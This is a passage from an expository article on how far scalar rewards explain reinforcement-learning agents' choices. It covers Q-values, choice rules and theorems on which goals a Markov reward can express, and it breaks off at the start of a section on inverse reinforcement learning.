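# How much do scalar reward signals explain an agent's choices?

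## Reward, expected reward and what it means to explain a choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and selects actions, such as a game-playing program, a warehouse robot or a rat in a maze. The reward is a single number, which is why researchers call it scalar. Engineers use the method to train robots, game players and language models. Psychologists and neuroscientists use its mathematics to model how people and animals choose.

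In this framework, the default explanation for an agent's action is that it had the highest expected reward. Some agents are programmed to choose actions this way, but for others the explanation is a loose summary or false. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions and some care with the word "explain", which researchers use in at least four ways.

### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the agent is in some state, which is the situation it faces as far as it can observe. It takes an action, the state changes, and it receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. A policy may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability.

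*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the reward function as scalar feedback on the immediate outcome of an action in a given state. In engineering, people usually write this function. The designer of a robot that collects empty cans might give it +1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A robot learning to escape a maze often gets −1 for every step it spends inside, so a slower escape earns a lower total reward.

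Immediate reward is a poor guide by itself, since an action that pays now can ruin everything later. What the agent is supposed to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 on arrival. An agent that arrives after 15 steps has a discounted reward of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has 0.84, so the incentive to hurry is mild. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task has no last step.

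A Q-value attaches an expected return to one particular action. It is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a given policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ means that the Q-value is an average over chance outcomes, since two trips down the same corridor can end differently.

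### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A delivery robot in an office building might reach a junction where its program assigns a Q-value of 8.0 to turning left and 7.5 to turning right. The robot's "reward" at this point could mean any of four quantities.

The agent gets the received reward only after it turns left. Suppose that reward is −1, a penalty for the time spent in the corridor. This doesn't make turning left a mistake, because most of the reward comes later, at the recipient's door.

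Another is the expected return, the average the robot would collect over many deliveries that began with a left turn at this junction. This is a fact about the building and the robot's policy, and quite possibly nobody knows it.

The 8.0 in the robot's memory is the value it has learned, an estimate of that fact. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent revises the estimate after each step:

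$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate, and $s'$ is the state in which the agent ends up. Suppose the robot turns left, receives −1, and reaches a state whose best Q-value is 9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this experience gives a new estimate of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 for turning left. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the stored estimate drops from 8.0 to 7.91, even though nothing in the building has changed.

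A Q-value always refers to some policy. *Learning to Play* (2026), another textbook, distinguishes on-policy learning, which estimates values for the policy the agent currently follows, from off-policy learning, which estimates them for the best policy regardless of which policy the agent follows. Given the same reward function, a robot that still makes random turns could therefore learn a lower value for a narrow corridor beside a staircase with on-policy learning than with off-policy learning, because the on-policy average includes its own mistakes.

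The last number, utility, need not exist inside the robot. An observer can watch the robot's turns and write down a scale that fits them, which decision theorists call a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) says that a function $u$ represents a preference ordering if $u(A) \le u(B)$ exactly when the agent likes $B$ at least as much as $A$. Only the order matters under this definition, so for a robot that always turns left, the values 8.0 and 7.5 fit no better than 1 and 0, or 900 and −3. The observer needs choices among gambles to make the distances between options meaningful. In the encyclopedia's example, someone is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. That places Bangkok three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, though the scale's zero point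 and unit are still arbitrary.

Psychology papers use the letter Q for both of the last two quantities, which blurs the distinction between them. To model a volunteer in a learning experiment, researchers feed the volunteer's choices to a fitting program. According to the primer *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, the program usually returns one learning rate and one measure of noisiness for the whole session. The Q-values that follow from those parameters are the researchers' estimates, which may or may not correspond to anything in the volunteer's head.

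### What 8.0 against 7.5 leaves out

An engineer can see from the robot's two numbers that it ranks left above right, by a margin of 0.5. The margin is in units of discounted reward, so it means little to anyone who doesn't know what rewards and penalties the designers set. It is equivalent to about five seconds of delay if the penalty is 0.1 per second, or to half a delivery if the reward for completing one is 1. If the designers had doubled every reward and penalty, the values would be 16 and 15, and the ranking would be the same.

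The reason for the robot's preference cannot be recovered from these numbers. The left corridor may be shorter, it may be longer but emptier, so that the robot bumps into fewer people, or it may run past a charging point. Any of these cases could produce 8.0 and 7.5, because adding rewards together discards where they came from. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) makes the same criticism of scalar Q-values in general. A person can compare them to see how strongly the agent prefers an action, but cannot see the benefits and drawbacks behind the preference. The paper's remedy is to learn a separate Q-value for each type of reward.

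Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, argue that Q-values have meaning in terms of the reward function but not necessarily in terms of the task. In their example, a robot justifies a left turn by reporting a Q-value of −0.181. Although this may well be the highest value available, reporting it is "pointless for a non-expert user". They would have the robot report instead that turning left has a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal. They estimate this probability from a record of past runs, by learning it alongside the Q-values, or by transforming the Q-values themselves. A percentage is easier to understand, but it is still one number per action and does not explain why turning left is more likely to succeed.

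### From values to behaviour

The robot also needs a choice rule, because the Q-values alone don't determine what it will do. The simplest is the greedy rule, under which the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. A greedy robot turns left at this junction every time, and it would do the same if the values were 8.0 and 7.999.

A purely greedy agent has trouble learning because it never finds out whether the option it neglects has become better, so designers often add some exploration. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent picks the highest-valued action with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, half of the random picks are the better action, so the robot turns left 95% of the time. The size of the gap between the two values doesn't affect these probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning*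 tabulates the rule for values of 9.00 against 1.00 and of 5.10 against 4.90, and the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 in both cases.

The Boltzmann rule, which psychologists call softmax, does take the gap into account:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{Q(\text{left})/\tau}}{e^{Q(\text{left})/\tau} + e^{Q(\text{right})/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8.0-7.5)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. At $\tau = 1$ the robot turns left with probability 0.62, and at $\tau = 0.1$ with probability 0.99. The last column of the table shows the effect of a gap ten times as wide.

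| Choice rule | P(left), gap of 0.5 | P(left), gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Boltzmann, τ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Boltzmann, τ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

So the same pair of Q-values is compatible with a robot that never turns right and with one that turns right on 38 visits out of 100. The robots differ in their choice rule and its settings, which are not part of the reward. The value 0.99 appears twice in the table because the Boltzmann rule depends only on the gap between the Q-values divided by the temperature. *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* writes the two-option version with an inverse temperature, $\beta = 1/\tau$, and treats $\beta$ as a free parameter that researchers fit to people's choices. Someone who sees only a fixed set of choice frequencies cannot tell a strong preference with a lot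 of noise from a weak preference with little noise.

Randomness also complicates the explanation of a single turn. When the epsilon-greedy robot goes right, the correct explanation is that a random draw came up right, and that the designers included the draw so that the robot would keep sampling both corridors. Right did not have the highest expected reward. Some left turns are random too. In 100 visits the robot goes left about 95 times, and about 5 of those turns come from the random draw rather than the Q-values.

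### Agents that consult no values

All of this assumes a robot that looks up Q-values when it acts, which many agents do not do. *Reinforcement Learning* lists what the common algorithms learn. SARSA and Q-learning learn Q-values and derive their actions from them. REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, learns only a policy. PPO learns a policy and an estimate of how much better each action is than the agent's average.

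REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly. After each complete run, it changes the policy's parameters to make that run's actions more likely, in proportion to the return. Engineers usually subtract a benchmark from the return first. Suppose the benchmark at the junction is 7.8. A run that turned left and earned 8.4 then raises the probability of left, and a run that turned right and earned 7.1 lowers the probability of right. After enough runs, the policy might give left a probability of 0.95. The finished robot takes in its sensor readings, computes that probability and turns. It doesn't store the values 8.0 and 7.5 or compare them. Once training has stopped, the engineers could remove the reward function and the robot would keep turning left.

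In such an agent, reward shaped the policy only during training. An outsider can still estimate Q-values for the junction by sending the robot left and right many times and averaging the returns. These values are a sound measure of what each turn leads to under this policy, but the robot did not use them to choose. Algorithms like PPO are an intermediate case, since a learned value estimate guides training but the policy alone selects the action.

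### Four senses of "explain"

Whether reward explains the robot's turn depends on what the questioner wants. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes three aims of statistical modeling that apply well here too: describing data compactly, predicting new observations, and testing a causal explanation. Shmueli argues that scientists routinely mistake success at one for success at another. Researchers in explainable AI add a fourth aim, which is to help a person understand.

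The weakest sense of explaining a choice is to *represent* it, which means finding a scale on which the chosen option ranks highest. Some economists treat preferences as no more than summaries of choice behaviour, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that lies behind the behaviour and explains it. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that a utility function theorists derive from someone's preferences need not match the person's actual desires, and that a different formula might fit the person's psychology better. The same note still leans towards realism about beliefs and desires, on the ground that their existence best explains why the formula fits.

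A model *predicts* choices when it is right about cases that weren't used to build it. A good representation can fail at this, since a scale adjusted to fit a hundred past turns may be useless for predicting the next one. A good predictor can also be wrong about the mechanism. Shmueli shows that a false model sometimes predicts better than the true one. If the true model has many quantities to estimate from few data, errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than a simplification would. A colleague who has noticed that the robot goes left whenever the lights are on may predict its turns very well without knowing anything about Q-values.

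To identify the *cause* is to say what would have had to be different for the robot to turn right. In the greedy robot with stored values, overwriting the 8.0 with 7.0 changes the next turn, so the comparison of Q-values causes the choice. The robot that has only a policy has no stored values to overwrite, and changing its reward function does nothing until training resumes, when it may change the policy over many runs. Reward can therefore have shaped the robot in training without being anything it responds to at the junction. Researchers often use fitted models to look for causes in this sense too. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes the purpose of such models as probing the algorithms that underlie behaviour. That requires a claim about mechanism, which is harder to establish than a good fit.

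Making a choice *understandable* means giving a particular person an answer they can use. The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) collects findings from the social sciences on what people want from an explanation. They ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect a few selected causes, not the complete list, and a good explainer takes account of what they already believe. Statistical generalisations don't satisfy them unless a cause is also given. By that standard, "left scored 8.0 and right 7.5" has the right contrast but offers no cause that a visitor in the corridor would recognise. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, found that non-experts rated explanations based on the probability of success above technical ones generated from Q-values.

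However, a highly rated explanation can still be false. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn that plausible after-the-fact rationalisations with no basis in the agent's decision process can lead people to trust the agent more than they should. For example, most visitors would accept "It went left to avoid the crowd" as an explanation even if the robot could not detect crowds.

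## Theorems on which goals a single reward can express

Whether a reward can always represent an agent's goal is a mathematical question, and researchers have answered much of it since 2019. The answers vary with what counts as a goal and how much of the past the reward is allowed to depend on.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. If this is right, any purpose an office robot might have, such as delivering parcels quickly without bumping into people, can be expressed as a scalar reward.

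*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) goes further, hypothesising that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. In one of its examples, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, how to use tools and how to persuade people to help.

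The earlier hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while the later one is about which abilities come from pursuing a reward. Rewarding an agent for collecting pebbles could make it very clever even if many other goals could not be expressed as a reward. The theorems below are mostly about the earlier hypothesis, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

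### When a reward exists

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. In the paper, a goal is a preference ordering over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. Because most environments involve chance, the ordering also covers lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories.

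They begin with four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into A and B, with the same probability, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.
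- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.

Independence is the least obvious axiom. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. The chance of chocolate is the same in both, so only the fruit should matter.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average $u$. That already yields a reward of a kind. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a new step $t$ after a history $h$ as the change in utility:

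$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

Over a whole run, the rewards sum to the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one, because the intermediate terms cancel. Maximising the expected sum of these rewards is therefore the same as maximising expected utility.

Such a reward, however, can depend on anything that has ever happened. If the office wants its parcels delivered in the order in which they arrived, the reward for handing one over depends on the record of arrivals and earlier deliveries, which an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and the four conditions don't guarantee that one exists.

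For this Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step $t$ in front of two histories, A and B. The step may shrink the difference in value between them, but it has to shrink the difference by the same factor whichever two histories they are. In terms of utilities,

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. Since utilities are what the theorem is supposed to deliver, the official version mentions only indifference between lotteries:

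$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

When $\gamma(t)=1$, each side is a fair coin flip between two outcomes. Suppose A is a good day for the robot, B is a bad day and $t$ is a wait at the lift. On the left, the robot gets either a good day that starts with the wait or a bad day without it. On the right, it gets either a bad day that starts with the wait or a good day without it. A robot that meets the condition is indifferent between the two sides, because the wait is equally likely on both.

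The recursion follows in two lines. Choose the scale so that the empty history has utility 0, let B be the empty history, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the single step $t$. Then for any history $h$,

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Applying this repeatedly to the rest of the history gives $r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)+\cdots$, which is the usual return with a discount that can vary by step. The preferences determine the discount. If it is 1 everywhere, the agent maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards. A discount of 0 marks the end of an episode.

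The five conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and Bowling and colleagues provide a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. Sutton's hypothesis therefore holds for exactly the goals that satisfy all five. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the axioms settle the question but disputes that the goals of living organisms satisfy them.

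### A task that no Markov reward expresses

A goal that breaks the fifth condition can look ordinary. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. They consider three forms of task. Alice may have a set of acceptable policies, in which case the reward must give each of them a higher value from the start state than any policy outside the set. She may have a partial ordering of policies, with some great, some good and some to avoid. Or she may order trajectories, for instance by asking Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

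For each form, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. One example covers all three. Suppose a patrol robot alternates between an east room and a west room, whatever it does there. In each room it can switch its lamp on or leave it off, and the task is to have the lamp on in exactly one of the rooms. Let $D_E$ and $D_W$ be the discounted number of visits to each room, and let $R$ be the reward. The last column of the table gives the discounted number of visits with the lamp on when the robot starts in the east room and the discount factor is 0.9.

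| Lamp in east, west | Acceptable? | Value of the policy | Visits with lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | yes | $D_E R(E,\text{on}) + D_W R(W,\text{off})$ | 5.26 |
| off, on | yes | $D_E R(E,\text{off}) + D_W R(W,\text{on})$ | 4.74 |
| on, on | no | $D_E R(E,\text{on}) + D_W R(W,\text{on})$ | 10 |
| off, off | no | $D_E R(E,\text{off}) + D_W R(W,\text{off})$ | 0 |

The values of the two acceptable policies contain the same four terms as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs have equal totals for every $R$. A Markov reward that gave both acceptable policies higher values than both unacceptable ones would make the acceptable pair's total higher, so no such reward exists.

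Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. This axiom allows a preceding step to shrink the difference between two continuations, but not to reverse their order. Here the order reverses, because the designer prefers "off" after a step with the lamp on and "on" after a step with it off.

A proof by Abel and colleagues also gives a more general reason. If a policy falls short of the best one, changing its action in a single state can improve it. If we start from an acceptable policy and make such improvements one at a time, each new policy has a higher value than the last, so it must also be acceptable, and the series ends at the best policy. Single-state changes must therefore connect all the acceptable policies without passing through an unacceptable one. The two acceptable lamp policies differ in both rooms, and changing the action in only one room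 produces an unacceptable policy. For the same reason, no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position.

Alice can find out in advance whether her task has this problem. Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that writes the task as linear inequalities and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares don't indicate how often a designer would run into the problem, because nobody is likely to have a random set of policies as a goal.

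An easy way to fix the lamp task is to include the robot's last action in its state. A reward of 1 for doing something different from last time then ranks both acceptable policies above the other two. The original failure occurred because the state description left out something the task depends on. Designers can often add the missing information, but they have to notice it first, and recording more of the past in the state slows learning.

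### Several rewards, each with a minimum

Another solution is to use more than one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, replaces the single number with a list and counts a policy as acceptable if its total for every entry reaches a set minimum. Miura solves the two-room problem with a reward of (1, −1) for one of the actions, (0, 0) for the other, and minimums of 2 and −8. For the patrol robot, this means the discounted number of visits with the lamp on must lie between 2 and 8. The acceptable policies are within this range, at 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable ones are outside it, at 10 and 0.

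The method works for every set of deterministic policies that is not degenerate. A set is degenerate if an acceptable and an unacceptable policy lead to the same visits and actions, so no reward of any kind could separate the two policies. This happens, for example, when they differ only in a room that the robot never enters.

The proof is geometric. Each lamp policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits with the lamp on in the east room and in the west room. The four policies form the corners of a rectangle, with the acceptable ones at opposite corners. A single reward with a minimum corresponds to a straight line with the acceptable policies on one side and the unacceptable ones on the other, and no straight line can separate the two pairs of opposite corners. Two lines can, if each cuts off one unacceptable corner. In larger environments the plot has more dimensions, but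 every deterministic policy is still a corner of the set of possible visit counts, and a flat cut can always remove one corner without removing any other. Each cut corresponds to a reward with a minimum, so the number of rewards needed never exceeds the number of unacceptable policies.

That number can be large. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, so a task with two acceptable policies could need up to 79 rewards under this guarantee, though usually far fewer are enough. The separate rewards don't have to correspond to separate objectives. In the lamp example, the second reward is the first with its sign reversed, and having both a floor and a ceiling on one quantity solves the problem.

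The result is also limited to deterministic policies. A robot that tosses a coin in each room to decide whether to have the lamp on averages 5 discounted visits with the lamp on. It passes both tests, although it often does the same thing in both rooms. Its visit counts lie halfway between those of the two acceptable policies, so no choice of rewards and minimums could exclude it while admitting both of them.

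### What weighted sums miss

Most designers with several objectives combine them into one number, and Silver and colleagues argue for scalar reward partly because it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that optimising a weighted sum rules out some good compromises.

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and courtesy. All three are on the Pareto front, since none of them beats another on both counts. If speed has weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and courtesy has weight $1-w$, the routes score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weighting ranks the third route first. An agent that maximises its worse score would choose the third route, because the minimums are 0, 0 and 4. Vamplew and colleagues describe such options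 as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, where no linear weighting favours them.

The example is correct, but it doesn't show that one number is too few. The agent that maximises its worse score has a scalar utility for each outcome, namely the lower of the two scores. Its preferences over lotteries can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which means that a history-dependent reward exists. A weighted sum of the scores can't express these preferences. Neither can a Markov reward if the scores build up over many steps, because the value of the next point depends on the totals so far. If the agent has 3 points for speed and 1 for courtesy, another point for courtesy raises the minimum, but another point for speed doesn't. A designer can make a Markov reward possible by including the running totals in the state, as with the lamp.

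If the agent cares about the lower of its two long-run averages, rather than the lower score on each run, it should toss a coin between the first two routes instead of choosing (4, 4). The coin toss gives it an average of (5, 5). This agent is indifferent between the first two routes but prefers a random mixture of them to either one, which violates independence. No utility function over histories can therefore represent its preferences, however much memory the state includes.

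Most of the multi-objective results in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concern objectives of the second type, which are defined on averages. Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as such an objective in the same environment. They require the whole order to match because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the order, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore can't express any objective that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes maximising the worst average, counting how many averages reach a threshold, maximising one average subject to a minimum for another, and strict priorities.

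### Strict priorities and limits

Strict priorities are the strongest example that Vamplew and colleagues give, because no single number can represent them even for an agent with perfect memory. Under strict priorities, also called a lexicographic ordering, the agent compares options on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces the problem to continuity. A robot might prefer a fast delivery to a slow one but treat any risk of injuring someone as unacceptable. Continuity requires that some gamble between a fast delivery and an injury be exactly as good as a slow delivery. No such gamble exists, because the gamble is worse than the slow delivery at any risk of injury above zero and better at zero risk.

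A scalar reward has to assign the injury a finite penalty. If the reward is +1 for a parcel and −999 for an injury, the robot will accept a run as long as the risk of injury is below 1 in 1,000. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that, even without continuity, preferences that meet completeness, transitivity and independence can always be represented by a list of numbers compared in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to agents that act over many steps. They get the same recursion, with vectors in place of $r$ and $u$ and a matrix in place of the discount. If there is a single unacceptable outcome, two numbers are enough, one for the probability of avoiding it and one for the expected reward if it is avoided. In their illustration, the agent gives up a large reward on one side of a small map because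 the other side is safer, but it goes for the reward from another position where both directions are equally risky. They also prove that such an agent has a best policy that is deterministic and doesn't depend on where it starts.

Shakerinava and colleagues point out two limits on how much this matters for the reward hypothesis: objectives which allow no trade-off may be less common in practice, and a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a known and fixed environment. For example, if there are finitely many policies and the designer knows the smallest difference in risk between them, a large enough penalty ranks them correctly. Strict priorities are also hard to use in practice, because almost everything a real robot does slightly changes the risk of an accident. Two options would rarely tie on risk, so the robot's deliveries would hardly ever count, and its designer would probably go back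 to a finite penalty for accidents.

Limits on an average are more common in engineering, and they violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as it can while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A delivers 5 parcels for 10 units. Plan B delivers 8 for 14, which exceeds the limit, so the designer prefers A. Plan C delivers 4 parcels for 4 units. An even mix of A and C averages 4.5 parcels for 7 units, while an even mix of B and C averages 6 parcels for 9. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the designer now prefers the one with B. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and conclude that such objectives don't always count as goals under their definition. One could just as well conclude that the definition is too narrow, since it's ordinary to want limits on energy use.

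### Risk and possibility

Silver and colleagues also say that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. A risk-neutral agent prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model a more cautious agent by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the payoff, so that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their returns can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. So no second reward can have a return equal to the logarithm of the first reward's return, and the same is true for the other standard risk-averse functions.

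A small example from Bowling and colleagues shows why. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. The second plan is better if the penalty per unit of variance is more than 2, but the agent has to know the first reward to follow it. A Markov policy can therefore carry out the plan only if the state includes that reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites recent work that generalises this idea. An agent that keeps a running stock of past reward can pursue goals such as keeping its return within a certain range.

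So Silver and colleagues are right about risk only if the state keeps enough of the past. Skalse and Abate concede this for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each final state, so a reward at the end can be any function of the total. But they object that the designer would have to know the environment in detail to write such a reward, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

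Their third class of tasks, which they call modal, also requires knowledge of the environment. Modal tasks concern what an agent could do. For example, a robot can satisfy the instruction "always be able to get back to the charger" without ever going back. In any one building, a reward can express this instruction by penalizing the robot for entering places from which it can't reach the charger. But someone has to work out which places those are, and a new door that locks behind the robot would make the list wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward expresses a modal task in all environments, except where the task's dependence on the environment makes no real difference. Abel and colleagues prove a related result for ordinary tasks, showing that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

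### From existence to use

Where a reward exists, the theorems explain little about how the agent works, because they start from preferences and construct numbers to fit them. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for this that never examines the agent's program or brain. It sorts short histories from worst to best, finds the gamble between the two extremes that is equally preferred to each history, and calculates rewards and discounts from the resulting probabilities.

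The numbers a reward function returns are partly arbitrary, like those of any utility scale. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning, so two different reward functions can have the same meaning if they lead to the same ordering of policies.

The same behaviour can count as rational or irrational depending on how the conditions for rationality are stated. The Boltzmann robot turns right on 38 visits out of 100, although it values left more highly. This seems to violate independence, because a mixture of left and right should be worse than left alone. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment and exempts the agent's own randomness. Under that reading, the robot is rational and maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. An observer could describe it equally well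 as a noisy maximiser of the plain reward, and the theorem does not determine which description matches the robot's program.

Some researchers don't expect a goal to match anything inside the agent. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett and argues that whether an agent has a goal depends on whether an observer finds it useful to describe the agent that way. Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the four conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour someone produces in pursuit of it. This protects the theorem, but it also means that a person whose goal can be represented perfectly may act in ways that the representation doesn't predict.

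Vamplew and colleagues illustrate the practical side of the problem with an example from Silver and colleagues, a squirrel whose reward is survival. They write that even if this description is true, it doesn't help anyone understand the squirrel's mechanisms or build a machine that behaves like a squirrel.

Skalse and Abate note that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. The simplest such reward is 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. For example, a robot might be hard-wired to turn left when the lights are on and right when they are off. It maximises a reward of 1 for obeying that rule, so turning left when the lights are on does have the highest expected reward. But explaining the left turn by this reward adds nothing to the fact that the robot follows its rule.

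## Attempts to work out the reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to find a reward that does more than restate the agent's policy. The observer supplies a record of the agent's actions, a description of its environment and an assumption about how the agent chooses actions given a reward. An algorithm then searches for a reward that would have led the agent to act as recorded.

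Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning to the economists' practice of inferring preferences from choices, and distinguish two uses of the method. An engineer who wants a car to imitate a human driver needs a reward that leads to good driving, even if it isn't the driver's own. Someone who wants to know what the driver was trying to do needs the driver's actual reward, which is much harder to find.

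Most algorithms assume that the agent acts optimally, follows the Boltzmann rule, or maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Assuming only optimality constrains the reward very little, because every policy is optimal if the reward is 0 everywhere. The early algorithms therefore looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

### When the explanation is circular

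Suppose an observer sees the delivery robot turn left at the junction and assumes that it acts optimally. The algorithm can then only return a reward under which left has a higher Q-value than right. If the observer says that the robot turned left because left had the higher expected reward, the explanation only repeats the assumption. If the robot had turned right, the same procedure would have produced a reward favouring right and an equally good explanation.

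To avoid circular reasoning, the observer has to test the reward on choices that weren't used to fit it. For example, they could infer a reward from a month of deliveries, then close a corridor and predict which detour the robot will take. A correct prediction is evidence for the reward, since the robot could have gone another way. Some rival rewards will always predict the same detour, and the more of them there are, the weaker the evidence is.

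### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the best-known family of rivals while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

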